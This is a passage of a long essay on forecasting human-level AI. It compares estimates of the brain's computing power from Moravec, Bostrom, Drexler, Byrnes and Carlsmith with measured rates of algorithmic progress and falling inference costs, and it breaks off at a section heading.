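Moravec's result of 10^14 depends heavily on his decision to scale by volume. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12. Bostrom describes the method as multiplying a capacity per neuron by the number of neurons, but Moravec could not have reached 10^14 that way. On his figures, the brain has about 100 times as much tissue per neuron as the retina, so scaling by volume assumes that each brain neuron does 100 times as much computation. This may be fair if the extra tissue consists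 mostly of connections to other cells, but no measurement of the retina can confirm it.

As supporting evidence, Moravec cited Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brainpower with an efficiency of one thirtieth on a task as strange as chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth might have seemed about as plausible.

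### Replacing neurons a thousand at a time

By counting signals in the brain, Bostrom estimated its processing at 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's estimate of 10^14. He took that gap as the amount compression might save. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, the range he considered, a thousandfold saving would make the necessary hardware available ten to fifteen years sooner.

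Nobody has measured this factor. It is the ratio of two rough estimates, and the higher one assumes that every synapse carries 100 signals a second. At the much lower firing rates that Carlsmith prefers, the ratio falls to between 2.5 and 25. Much of the apparent saving may come from overestimating how often neurons fire, which would leave less redundancy for an efficient program to remove.

Bostrom expected researchers to reduce the computation needed in two stages. They would first replace the detailed neuron with a simple standard unit. Neuroscientists can use any amount of computation to model a single cell's chemistry and electricity, but much of that detail may make no difference to what the whole network achieves. Bostrom thought an intelligent network could work with many kinds of neuron-like units. In the second stage, researchers would replace each module of 1,000 neurons with something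 that needs less computation than 1,000 simulated neurons. He thought they would probably know enough to do this by the time they understood the brain's wiring well enough to connect the simple units properly.

Bostrom saw a problem with the second stage. If researchers can build the efficient modules only after they have built a whole brain, they will already have human-level AI before they can compress it. Compression would then let later systems run on less hardware, but the first one would arrive no sooner, so a forecast based on 10^14 would be too early. He did expect that anyone able to simulate the brain neuron by neuron would also have found at least some shortcuts, so he was willing to move his date based on 10^17 slightly earlier.

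Engineers avoided this problem with the retina. They knew what the output should be, so they wrote edge detectors without first simulating a retina. Nobody can specify the output of most of the cortex so exactly. Training is another way around the problem, because a network can learn a task from examples even if nobody knows how the brain does it. The trained network may also need less computation than the brain's own circuit.

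### Comparing trained networks with parts of the brain

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used trained neural networks to estimate the computing power of the whole brain. He took networks that did a narrow task about as well as people and worked out how much computing power they needed to run at human speed. He then guessed what share of the brain's activity the same task would occupy, and divided the computing power by that share to get a figure for the whole brain. The method requires no assumptions about what happens inside a neuron.

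One of his examples was Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu. It could match or beat human accuracy in transcribing English and Mandarin, and it needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler thought that the parts of the cortex relevant to this task, which process sounds and the meaning of words, probably make up more than 1 per cent of the brain. If transcription occupied a tenth of that tissue, it would use about a thousandth of the brain, so

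10^9 FLOP/s ÷ 1/1,000 = 10^12 FLOP/s

for the whole brain. A petaflop machine, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, is a thousand times faster than that.

He did the same for image recognition and translation, using Google systems, and added Moravec's retina estimate as a cross-check. The last column of the table gives the share of the brain at which a petaflop would be just enough.

| Task | Running compute at human speed (FLOP/s) | Assumed share of the brain | Implied whole brain (FLOP/s) | Break-even share for a petaflop |
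|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing ten images a second | 10^10 | 1/1,000 | 10^13 | 1/100,000 |
| Transcribing one speaker | 10^9 | 1/1,000 | 10^12 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1/100 | 10^13 | 1/10,000 |
| Matching the retina | 10^9 | 1/100,000 | 10^14 | 1/1,000,000 |

All four results are below a petaflop. Drexler thought the retina figure should be lower still, because a working retina is probably more active than the same volume of average brain tissue. AI Impacts (2015) included his result in a list of brain estimates, last updated in 2019, that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, so his figures are near the bottom.

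Language models allow a comparison with a broader range of abilities. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post written when Nvidia's H100 was its latest AI chip, estimated that a leading model uses 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP for one forward pass, the computation that produces one token (a word or part of a word). At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, such a model would need 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s. If its abilities corresponded to a tenth of the brain, matching the whole brain would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The one-tenth figure is as much a guess as Drexler's shares.

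### Could human-level AI run on a gaming PC?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes gave a 75 per cent probability that one high-end gaming PC could run human-level AI at human speed, where human-level means as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. The PC would contain Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card then on sale that performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gave an 85 per cent probability that a gaming PC of 2033 could run such a system at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both probabilities assume that researchers have already spent about three years improving the program after learning how to build it, so the first such system could need far more computing power.

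Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of signals and argued for the low end. He thought 10^14 synapses was a much better guess than 10^15, partly because many neurons have fewer synapses than the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also preferred a firing rate of 0.1 per second. He thought one FLOP per signal was enough, based on an account he found plausible, in which the synapses and dendrites of cortical neurons mostly combine their inputs with simple logic (ANDs and ORs). These choices give between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s before any compression.

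He then divided the estimate by perhaps another 100, a number he says he gives without justification, to account for the difference between simulating neurons and running the brain's learning algorithms directly on a chip. Applied in full, that would leave 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, so he regards 10^14 as a very conservative upper limit. He expects the saving to come mainly from the hardware, not from engineers finding a much better design than the brain's, since some of the brain's structure may exist only to cope with slow cells. He thinks the whole cerebellum, for instance, is a massive workaround for slow signals between neurons.

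Exact imitation can take a lot of computing power. In December 2025 Byrnes illustrated this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s could imitate it well enough to play its games, with special fixes for some of them. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had 120 times the clock speed of those earlier PCs. But even the rough imitation needed eight times the console's clock speed, and its programmers could see at once if a shortcut had spoiled the game, a test that neuroscientists usually lack when they simplify a brain circuit.

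Chess is a better example, because a chess program can replace human thought without imitating it. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any person. As a rough check, Byrnes compares a superhuman chess network, which probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable parameters, with a honeybee, which has perhaps a billion synapses. If Christiano is right, Deep Blue was a poor measure of how much computation chess requires, which weakens Moravec's cross-check. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better.

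#### Memory

A program must also fit in memory. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. He was encouraged that this matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS at the usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes, 10,000 times less. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex holds roughly the same knowledge as a large language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and general facts, and that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would give about the same total. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

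Byrnes revised this estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with a limit of 100 gigabytes. That much data would not fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, and the card could read it only ten times a second. He still kept his headline probabilities.

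He also recognized that a learning system may need much more memory than its final knowledge takes up, because it must track many hypotheses that later prove false. Machine-learning engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. This resembles Bostrom's difficulty with the thousand-neuron modules, since someone has to build the large program before the compact one becomes available.

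Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-based forecasts, raised an objection about compression. As Byrnes understood it, a program that stores its memories more compactly may need more FLOP/s to use them. Byrnes replied with a comparison to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. A forward and a backward pass through GPT-3, roughly what it takes to learn from one piece of text, may use 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it spends 0.3 seconds on a thought, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3's two passes. The brain's bulky storage therefore doesn't seem to reduce the computation it needs. Byrnes treated the comparison as loose, and lowered his probabilities a little after hearing Cannell's criticism.

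#### How far compression could go

Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's far more extreme claim that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also would not be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes found it plausible that the 286 is too slow, because a program that handles live video must perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and that alone takes more operations per second than the chip has clock cycles. The chip also cannot address more than 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little for the knowledge that a person uses.

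Other forecasters expect AI to need much more computing power. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for AI at human parity, measured five years after its first demonstration. This is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. He suspects that some of the difference arises because the test in the Metaculus question is much easier than matching von Neumann, and an enormous, inefficient model might pass it.

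He thinks that if his estimate is badly wrong, the most likely reason is a similar outcome. AI researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with scale, and still not have found the principle several years later. Strong AI would then need far more hardware than the brain's example suggests, even if a compact program were possible.

### A short design can still be slow to run

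Ray Kurzweil has used the small size of the human genome to argue that the brain's design is simple enough for people to work out. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) similarly concluded from genome size that the brain consists largely of regular structures, which learning then trims. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of all its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, so a list of 10^14 connections would need nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, about a million times as many as the genome contains.

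The genome limits how complicated the brain's inborn design can be, but not how many operations the brain performs, because a short program can take a lot of computation to run. Moravec's edge detector has about 100 instructions, but applying it at a million points ten times a second takes 10^9 instructions per second.

The visual cortex is a similar case. Byrnes believes it contains hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which has to learn separately to detect edges. An artificial network can store a single edge detector and use it everywhere. This saves a lot of memory, but the network still has to do the detector's arithmetic at every point in the image.

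The size of the genome is more relevant to premise 3, that the software will exist by the time the hardware does or soon after. Bostrom thought human-level AI would be unexpectedly difficult if every mental function depended on its own intricate inborn wiring, and the genome's few billion bits leave limited room for such wiring. Three billion bits is still about 375 megabytes, which is a very large program if much of it matters. The genome also contains nothing that a person learns after birth, and it has no effect without a cell's machinery to read it.

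### Does one part of the brain represent the rest?

Moravec and Drexler both start from a small part of the brain's work and scale up. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight than one based on counting signals, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Bostrom had already considered this possibility and thought that the cortex, if anything, should be more redundant than the retina, because evolution has probably optimized low-level tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought. Programmers should therefore find more waste in the circuits used for abstract thought.

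That is a reasonable guess about redundancy, but the cortex also differs from the retina in that it keeps learning new tasks throughout life, which Moravec's edge detector can't do. Drexler excluded the formation of long-term memories from his measure of brain activity and separately discussed how much computation learning requires.

The programs may also do only part of what the tissue does. Moravec's 100 instructions reproduce the edge and motion signals that he took to be the retina's output. Researchers have since trained deep networks to model the responses of retinal neurons, and some whole-brain estimates based on these networks are higher. Carlsmith does not consider these estimates strong evidence. Predicting exactly when a cell will fire is also harder than sending the brain usable edge signals. He thinks estimates from the visual cortex are slightly more informative, and takes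 them as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

Drexler's networks did less than the brain regions he compared them with. A speech recognizer can transcribe a sentence without understanding it, and his image classifier sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, a small part of what people do with their eyes. He allowed for this by crediting the classifier with the work of only about 1 per cent of the visual cortex. That percentage did not come from an experiment, and any error in it throws off the estimate for the whole brain by the same factor. If the classifier does the work of a millionth of the brain instead of a thousandth, the estimate rises from 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and a petaflop machine would be too slow.

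Drexler acknowledged that the share of the brain each task uses was uncertain, but argued that loose limits were enough. For early vision, he thought a share above a tenth or below a thousandth would be hard to defend. If a petaflop were too little to match the brain, image recognition would have to occupy less than a hundred-thousandth of it, transcription less than a millionth and translation less than a ten-thousandth. He found it implausible that such different tasks would all take up so little.

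Drexler's argument is a good one against very high estimates, but the agreement between his examples is weak evidence. He chose the shares of the brain for speech, images and translation himself, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. He also had to choose tasks that AI could already do. AI systems are likely to master tasks that need little compute first, so his examples may lead us to underestimate the compute needed for the rest of the brain's work.

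### How complicated is a single neuron?

Moravec's 1,000 instructions a second per neuron would be much too few if each neuron did a lot of useful computation that a program could not simplify. Carlsmith calculated how much computing power several models of a neuron's firing would need for 10^11 neurons, and the totals differ by eleven orders of magnitude.

| Model of one neuron | Computation | Whole brain (FLOP/s, rounded) |
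|---|---|---|
| Simple rule from artificial networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | About 10^7 FLOP every millisecond | 10^21 |
| Detailed model of a large cortical neuron | Perhaps 10^10 FLOP every millisecond | 10^24 |

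The relation between the last two rows supports compression, although the rows themselves seem to count against it. In tests by Beniaguev and colleagues, their deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed neuron model it imitates, so the network is itself an example of compression, even though it needs far more compute than the models above it. Carlsmith used that speed-up to make his very rough estimate for the last row.

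There is some evidence that much simpler models are enough. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations, and he claimed that a class of detailed models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type differs from it only by a change of coordinates. Dong Song, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, said that the effects of the ion channels in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are highly redundant, so fewer equations could reproduce the same behaviour. Christiano could not think of a computation for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model would have a useful property, as a building block, that simpler units lack.

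Artificial networks do impressive things with even simpler units. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function to the total, and designers can often swap one such function for another. If neurons are similar, exactly what makes them fire may matter little. Carlsmith found this suggestive but noted that artificial networks could succeed even if biological neurons worked very differently.

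Other evidence favours more detailed models. Simulations of simple spiking neurons can need time steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce some network behaviour correctly, which means 1,000 times as many updates as with one-millisecond steps. Stephen Larson doubted that very simplified neurons would be adequate, based on his work on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. Carlsmith took Izhikevich's model as a decent default, which implies about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

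Neuroscientists mostly work with fairly simple models, but they choose a model for what they can learn from it with the data and computers they have. A researcher who uses simple models may still believe that only complex ones would reproduce the brain's abilities, and one who builds complex models may be trying to find out which details are safe to remove. Many of the experts told Carlsmith that opinions on how much detail is needed, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the assumptions of a person's training, or a wish for one's own research to be important.

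## How much have better algorithms reduced the need for hardware?

Nobody can yet test how much less computation than the brain a program could use to do the same work, but researchers can measure how much more efficient AI programs have become. They fix a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and find the least computation anyone needed each year to train a system to that level. The decline in that amount is called algorithmic progress, although most measurements of it also include gains from better training data.

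If the computation needed to train a system of a given quality falls threefold in a year, the same machines can train three such systems in the time they used to need for one. For that task, this is equivalent to having three times as much hardware. Forecasters therefore multiply the gain from algorithms by the growth in physical computation and call the product effective compute.

### Measuring progress on a fixed task

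In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an influential early study from the AI company OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of photographs from the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown trained each later network until it reached that accuracy, then calculated the compute used by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it.

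EfficientNet, released in 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass used half as much computation. The computation required halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Moore's law at its original rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. This figure multiplies a 25-fold gain from algorithms by a 300,000-fold increase in physical computation.

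Small choices affect the estimated gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. The task matters even more, since Hernandez and Brown found a 61x gain in machine translation in only three years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a different method. They worked mostly at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and they collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 instead of retraining old ones. They then fitted an equation for a model's error at predicting the next piece of text:

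error = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues represented algorithmic progress by letting each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, so a model from 2020 could perform like a much larger one from 2015. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so savings in N and D multiply.

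"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000x. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no comparison in the paper's data reached even 10,000x, partly because early researchers never trained their models with enormous amounts of computation.

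By 2025 most tests were too easy for the best models within a year or two, which made long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They described each model's score, C, as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training computation, k is the capability that extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give about 6x a year.

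To find k, they needed models of different sizes that developers had trained in the same way. They had only three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Llama 2 gave a rate of about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 about 20x, and their estimates ranged from 1x to 50x overall. The rate was higher for Llama 3.1 because its k was much lower, which they could not explain. A low k means that extra computation accounts for little of the improvement in AI, so better algorithms must account for more.

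### Leaders and followers

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, the author picked out the models that had reached that score with less training computation than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum was falling. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores the author trusted most was about 60x.

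The individual lines vary from 2x to about 30,000x a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When the author removed them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because later models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests. But the critic's forecast for one level of performance implied a fall of about 13x over the following year. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

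| Study | Systems | Annual fall in training computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models on 38 tests | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around a central 20x |

MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the computation needed to repeat what another system has already done falls. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the most advanced systems for the same computation. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on text written by the leading model and know the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such text from their main estimate where they could identify them, whereas MIRI included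 them. Ho and colleagues also tried a direct method much like MIRI's and got a median of about 10x a year, but considered it unreliable.

Progress at the frontier is more relevant to when the first strong AI arrives, while catch-up progress matters more for how soon other developers could build a second one. The MIRI estimate also includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. The 2024 estimate excludes those gains, so part of the difference between 3x and 16x comes from MIRI's wider definition.

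Every estimate also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an early model can reach it with modest extra computation. An early model might have needed almost unlimited computation to reach a hard target, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

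### Which inventions produced the gains?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, such as better rules for adjusting the parameters and better ways to represent word order. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total saving of 21.7x over an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before 2017. A model with all the changes achieved only 7.9x, evidently because some of their effects overlapped.

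The researchers found much larger gains when they varied the scale of training. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced the LSTM after 2017. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a saving of 352x. The researchers attributed another 3.7x to the Chinchilla rule of 2022, under which developers increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, and 2.6x to everything else they counted. These gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

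These are long extrapolations, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But if the pattern holds, small developers have gained much less than the headline rates imply. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the decade's algorithmic progress at perhaps 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years.

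It would also mean that progress depends on growing budgets. Part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions would come from companies running a few inventions at ever larger scale, and that part could slow if spending on computation slowed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a company may keep other gains secret. The rate of progress for the whole industry may therefore differ from the rate at its leading firms.

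The choice of baseline can also change the measured rate of progress. Many recent Transformers use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network at a time and is roughly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. As training runs grow, its advantage over the LSTM increases by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over the ordinary Transformer stays roughly twofold. A researcher could therefore use the same series of models to report rapid progress relative to a design from 2012 or no progress relative to today's designs.

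### How much of it is data?

The inventions described so far do not include better training texts, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of data from that of algorithms in 2024. Patel and Han tried to separate the two using small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared successive published model-building recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with successive public collections of text. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later ones drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han found that the better data contributed more than the better recipes, though they warned against concluding that the work on models had hardly mattered.

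*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reached a similar view, but reported signs that algorithms had recently begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and some changes to network design. A large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues provides evidence against attributing most of the progress to data. Most of the older web collections it tested were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection.

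Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten or more. It also finds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. For the basic training of language models up to 2023, a threefold fall each year is a reasonable central figure. There is substantial evidence of faster progress since then, but much of it concerns matching capabilities that earlier models had already reached.

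### Making a trained system cheaper to run

The computation needed to run a trained model has also fallen. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 network could match AlexNet, which was five years older, with 18 times less computation per image. Developers of language models use several methods to achieve such savings, and each has a drawback.

Developers can train a smaller model for longer. A language model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, N, so halving N roughly halves the computation needed for each answer. The error equation that Ho and colleagues used gives the extra training required. Suppose for simplicity that the exponents α and β are both one third, and that the original model was the best its training budget allowed, which makes the two error terms equal. Halving N raises the first term by 26 per cent. To keep the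 same total error, the developer has to reduce the second term by 26 per cent, which takes about 2.5 times as much training text, D. Training computation, 6 × N × D, rises by only 23 per cent.

A model with a quarter of the parameters needs about 14 times as much text and 3.6 times as much training computation. With an eighth of the parameters, no amount of text is enough, because the first term alone is as large as the original total. Longer training can therefore make up for only a limited reduction in model size unless the algorithms or the data also improve.

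Distillation is another way to get a smaller model. Developers train the small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, which often teaches it more than the same amount of ordinary text would. Published figures for the small model usually leave out the computation that went into the large one. Once a system has an ability, distillation can give it to other models with little computation, but it does little to reduce the computation needed for the first such system.

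Lower numerical precision leaves the number of operations unchanged but reduces the hardware each one needs. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 30 billion parameters from 60 gigabytes to 15. Chips can also do more low-precision calculations per second. However, lower precision adds rounding error, which can damage the model's answers if the numbers become too coarse. Counts of FLOP don't include this saving, and Hernandez and Brown did not include it in their 44x figure.

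A mixture of experts saves computation by sending each token through only a few of the network's many parts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token. MIRI's analysis compared it with Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model released about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model scored higher on tests with about a tenth of the training computation. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens before answering, at a similar price per token.

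The inactive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model also take up memory, and moving data between the experts takes time. According to *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a slide presentation, the text such a model needs grows with its total parameters, including those inactive for a given token. For developers who are short of good text, this method may make the shortage worse.

### The price of a fixed score

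Companies seldom publish how much compute their models use to run, but they do publish prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a test. It estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a fixed score fell, using the models that offered the best score for their price.

The cost fell about 5x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12x a year on competition mathematics. The central estimate for a test of software repairs was also about 5x, but it was based on so few models that the interval included no decline. Estimates based on the price per token are much higher, from 10x to 1,000x a year, partly because they don't count the extra tokens that newer models generate.

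Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. After removing a hardware improvement of about 1.4x a year, they attributed the remaining decline of roughly 3x a year to algorithms. That figure applies only to the models with the best value at each date. Across all the open-weight models in their data, the adjusted cost of a given GPQA Diamond score did not fall. The rate also depended on the score. Among all models, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by only 1.7x.

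A factor of three per year is also close to the 2024 estimate for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two figures as agreeing measures of efficiency and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, argues that the similar rates measure different things and that distillation accounts for most of the fall in running costs. The second view seems safer, because distillation can make a model much cheaper to run without any advance in how developers train the most capable models.

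### Why the best systems cost more to use

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose between 3x and 18x a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes computation. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation used for an answer, so each equal gain takes several times as much computation as the last. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the better score costs ten times what the old one did.

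Some progress on AI tests comes from spending more on each answer. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software. The growth rates for frontier costs are rough, since only five to seven models set the records on each test.

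Reasoning also makes training efficiency harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in basic training computation. A study that counts only training would record this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though part of the gain requires extra computation that users pay for each time they ask a question. Developers could therefore be able to afford to train strong AI several years before most employers can afford to run it.

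### A worked example

If training a system takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, training it in four years will take 10^26/r^4 FLOP. The table also gives the training time on a machine that sustains one exaflop.

| Annual fall | Fall over four years | Remaining requirement (FLOP) | Training time at one exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 10^26 | 3.2 years |
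| 1.4x | 3.8x | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10 months |
| 3x | 81x | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2 weeks |
| 6x | 1,296x | 7.7 × 10^22 | 21 hours |

If the compute needed for training falls by 1.4x a year, it halves about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. After four years, the requirement would be about 340 times lower at 6x a year than at 1.4x, a difference of more than eight doublings of hardware. Both rates are within the range that Ho and colleagues gave in 2025. Forecasts like Cotra's, which start with a training requirement and reduce it each year, are therefore very sensitive to the rate.

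The table's figures also hold only if the savings apply equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their trend was not compelling evidence that anyone could train a very small model to match a much larger one. Some recent inventions may save a great deal of compute on a training run of 10^26 FLOP but little on one of 10^22.

### Abilities that no system has reached

Measurements of algorithmic progress give the rate at which compute requirements fall, but not how much compute strong AI would take with today's methods. Developers can record the compute used for an existing system, but nobody has such a record for strong AI. If it would take 10^26 FLOP today, four years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year would bring it within reach of many companies. If it would take 10^32, the same progress would still leave a requirement of more than 10^30.

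Efficiency could also improve at a different rate before an ability first appears. Hernandez and Brown thought it often improved faster then, which would make their 44x an underestimate of progress in image recognition, because their count begins with AlexNet and leaves out whatever AlexNet saved compared with earlier programs. They suggested that an enlarged version of DQN, an earlier program that learned to play video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to match it at Go. They measured a gain of only 8x for Go because their measurement began after strong Go programs already existed.

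But researchers choose tasks for these studies where AI has made obvious progress, usually after heavy investment. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the same techniques might bring only small gains on other problems, including some kinds of reasoning. Catch-up rates are an even poorer guide to abilities that no AI has reached, since there is no leading system to learn from. If strong AI depends on an idea that nobody has had, the compute needed to match existing models could fall quickly for years without bringing strong AI closer.

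## When did computers reach the brain estimates, and what followed?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all predicted when computers would be as fast as the human brain, and most of the years they named have passed. The fastest supercomputers exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by 2005 and Bostrom's in 2018, both about when Bostrom had expected, but strong AI did not arrive at either point.

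### Moravec's dates and prices

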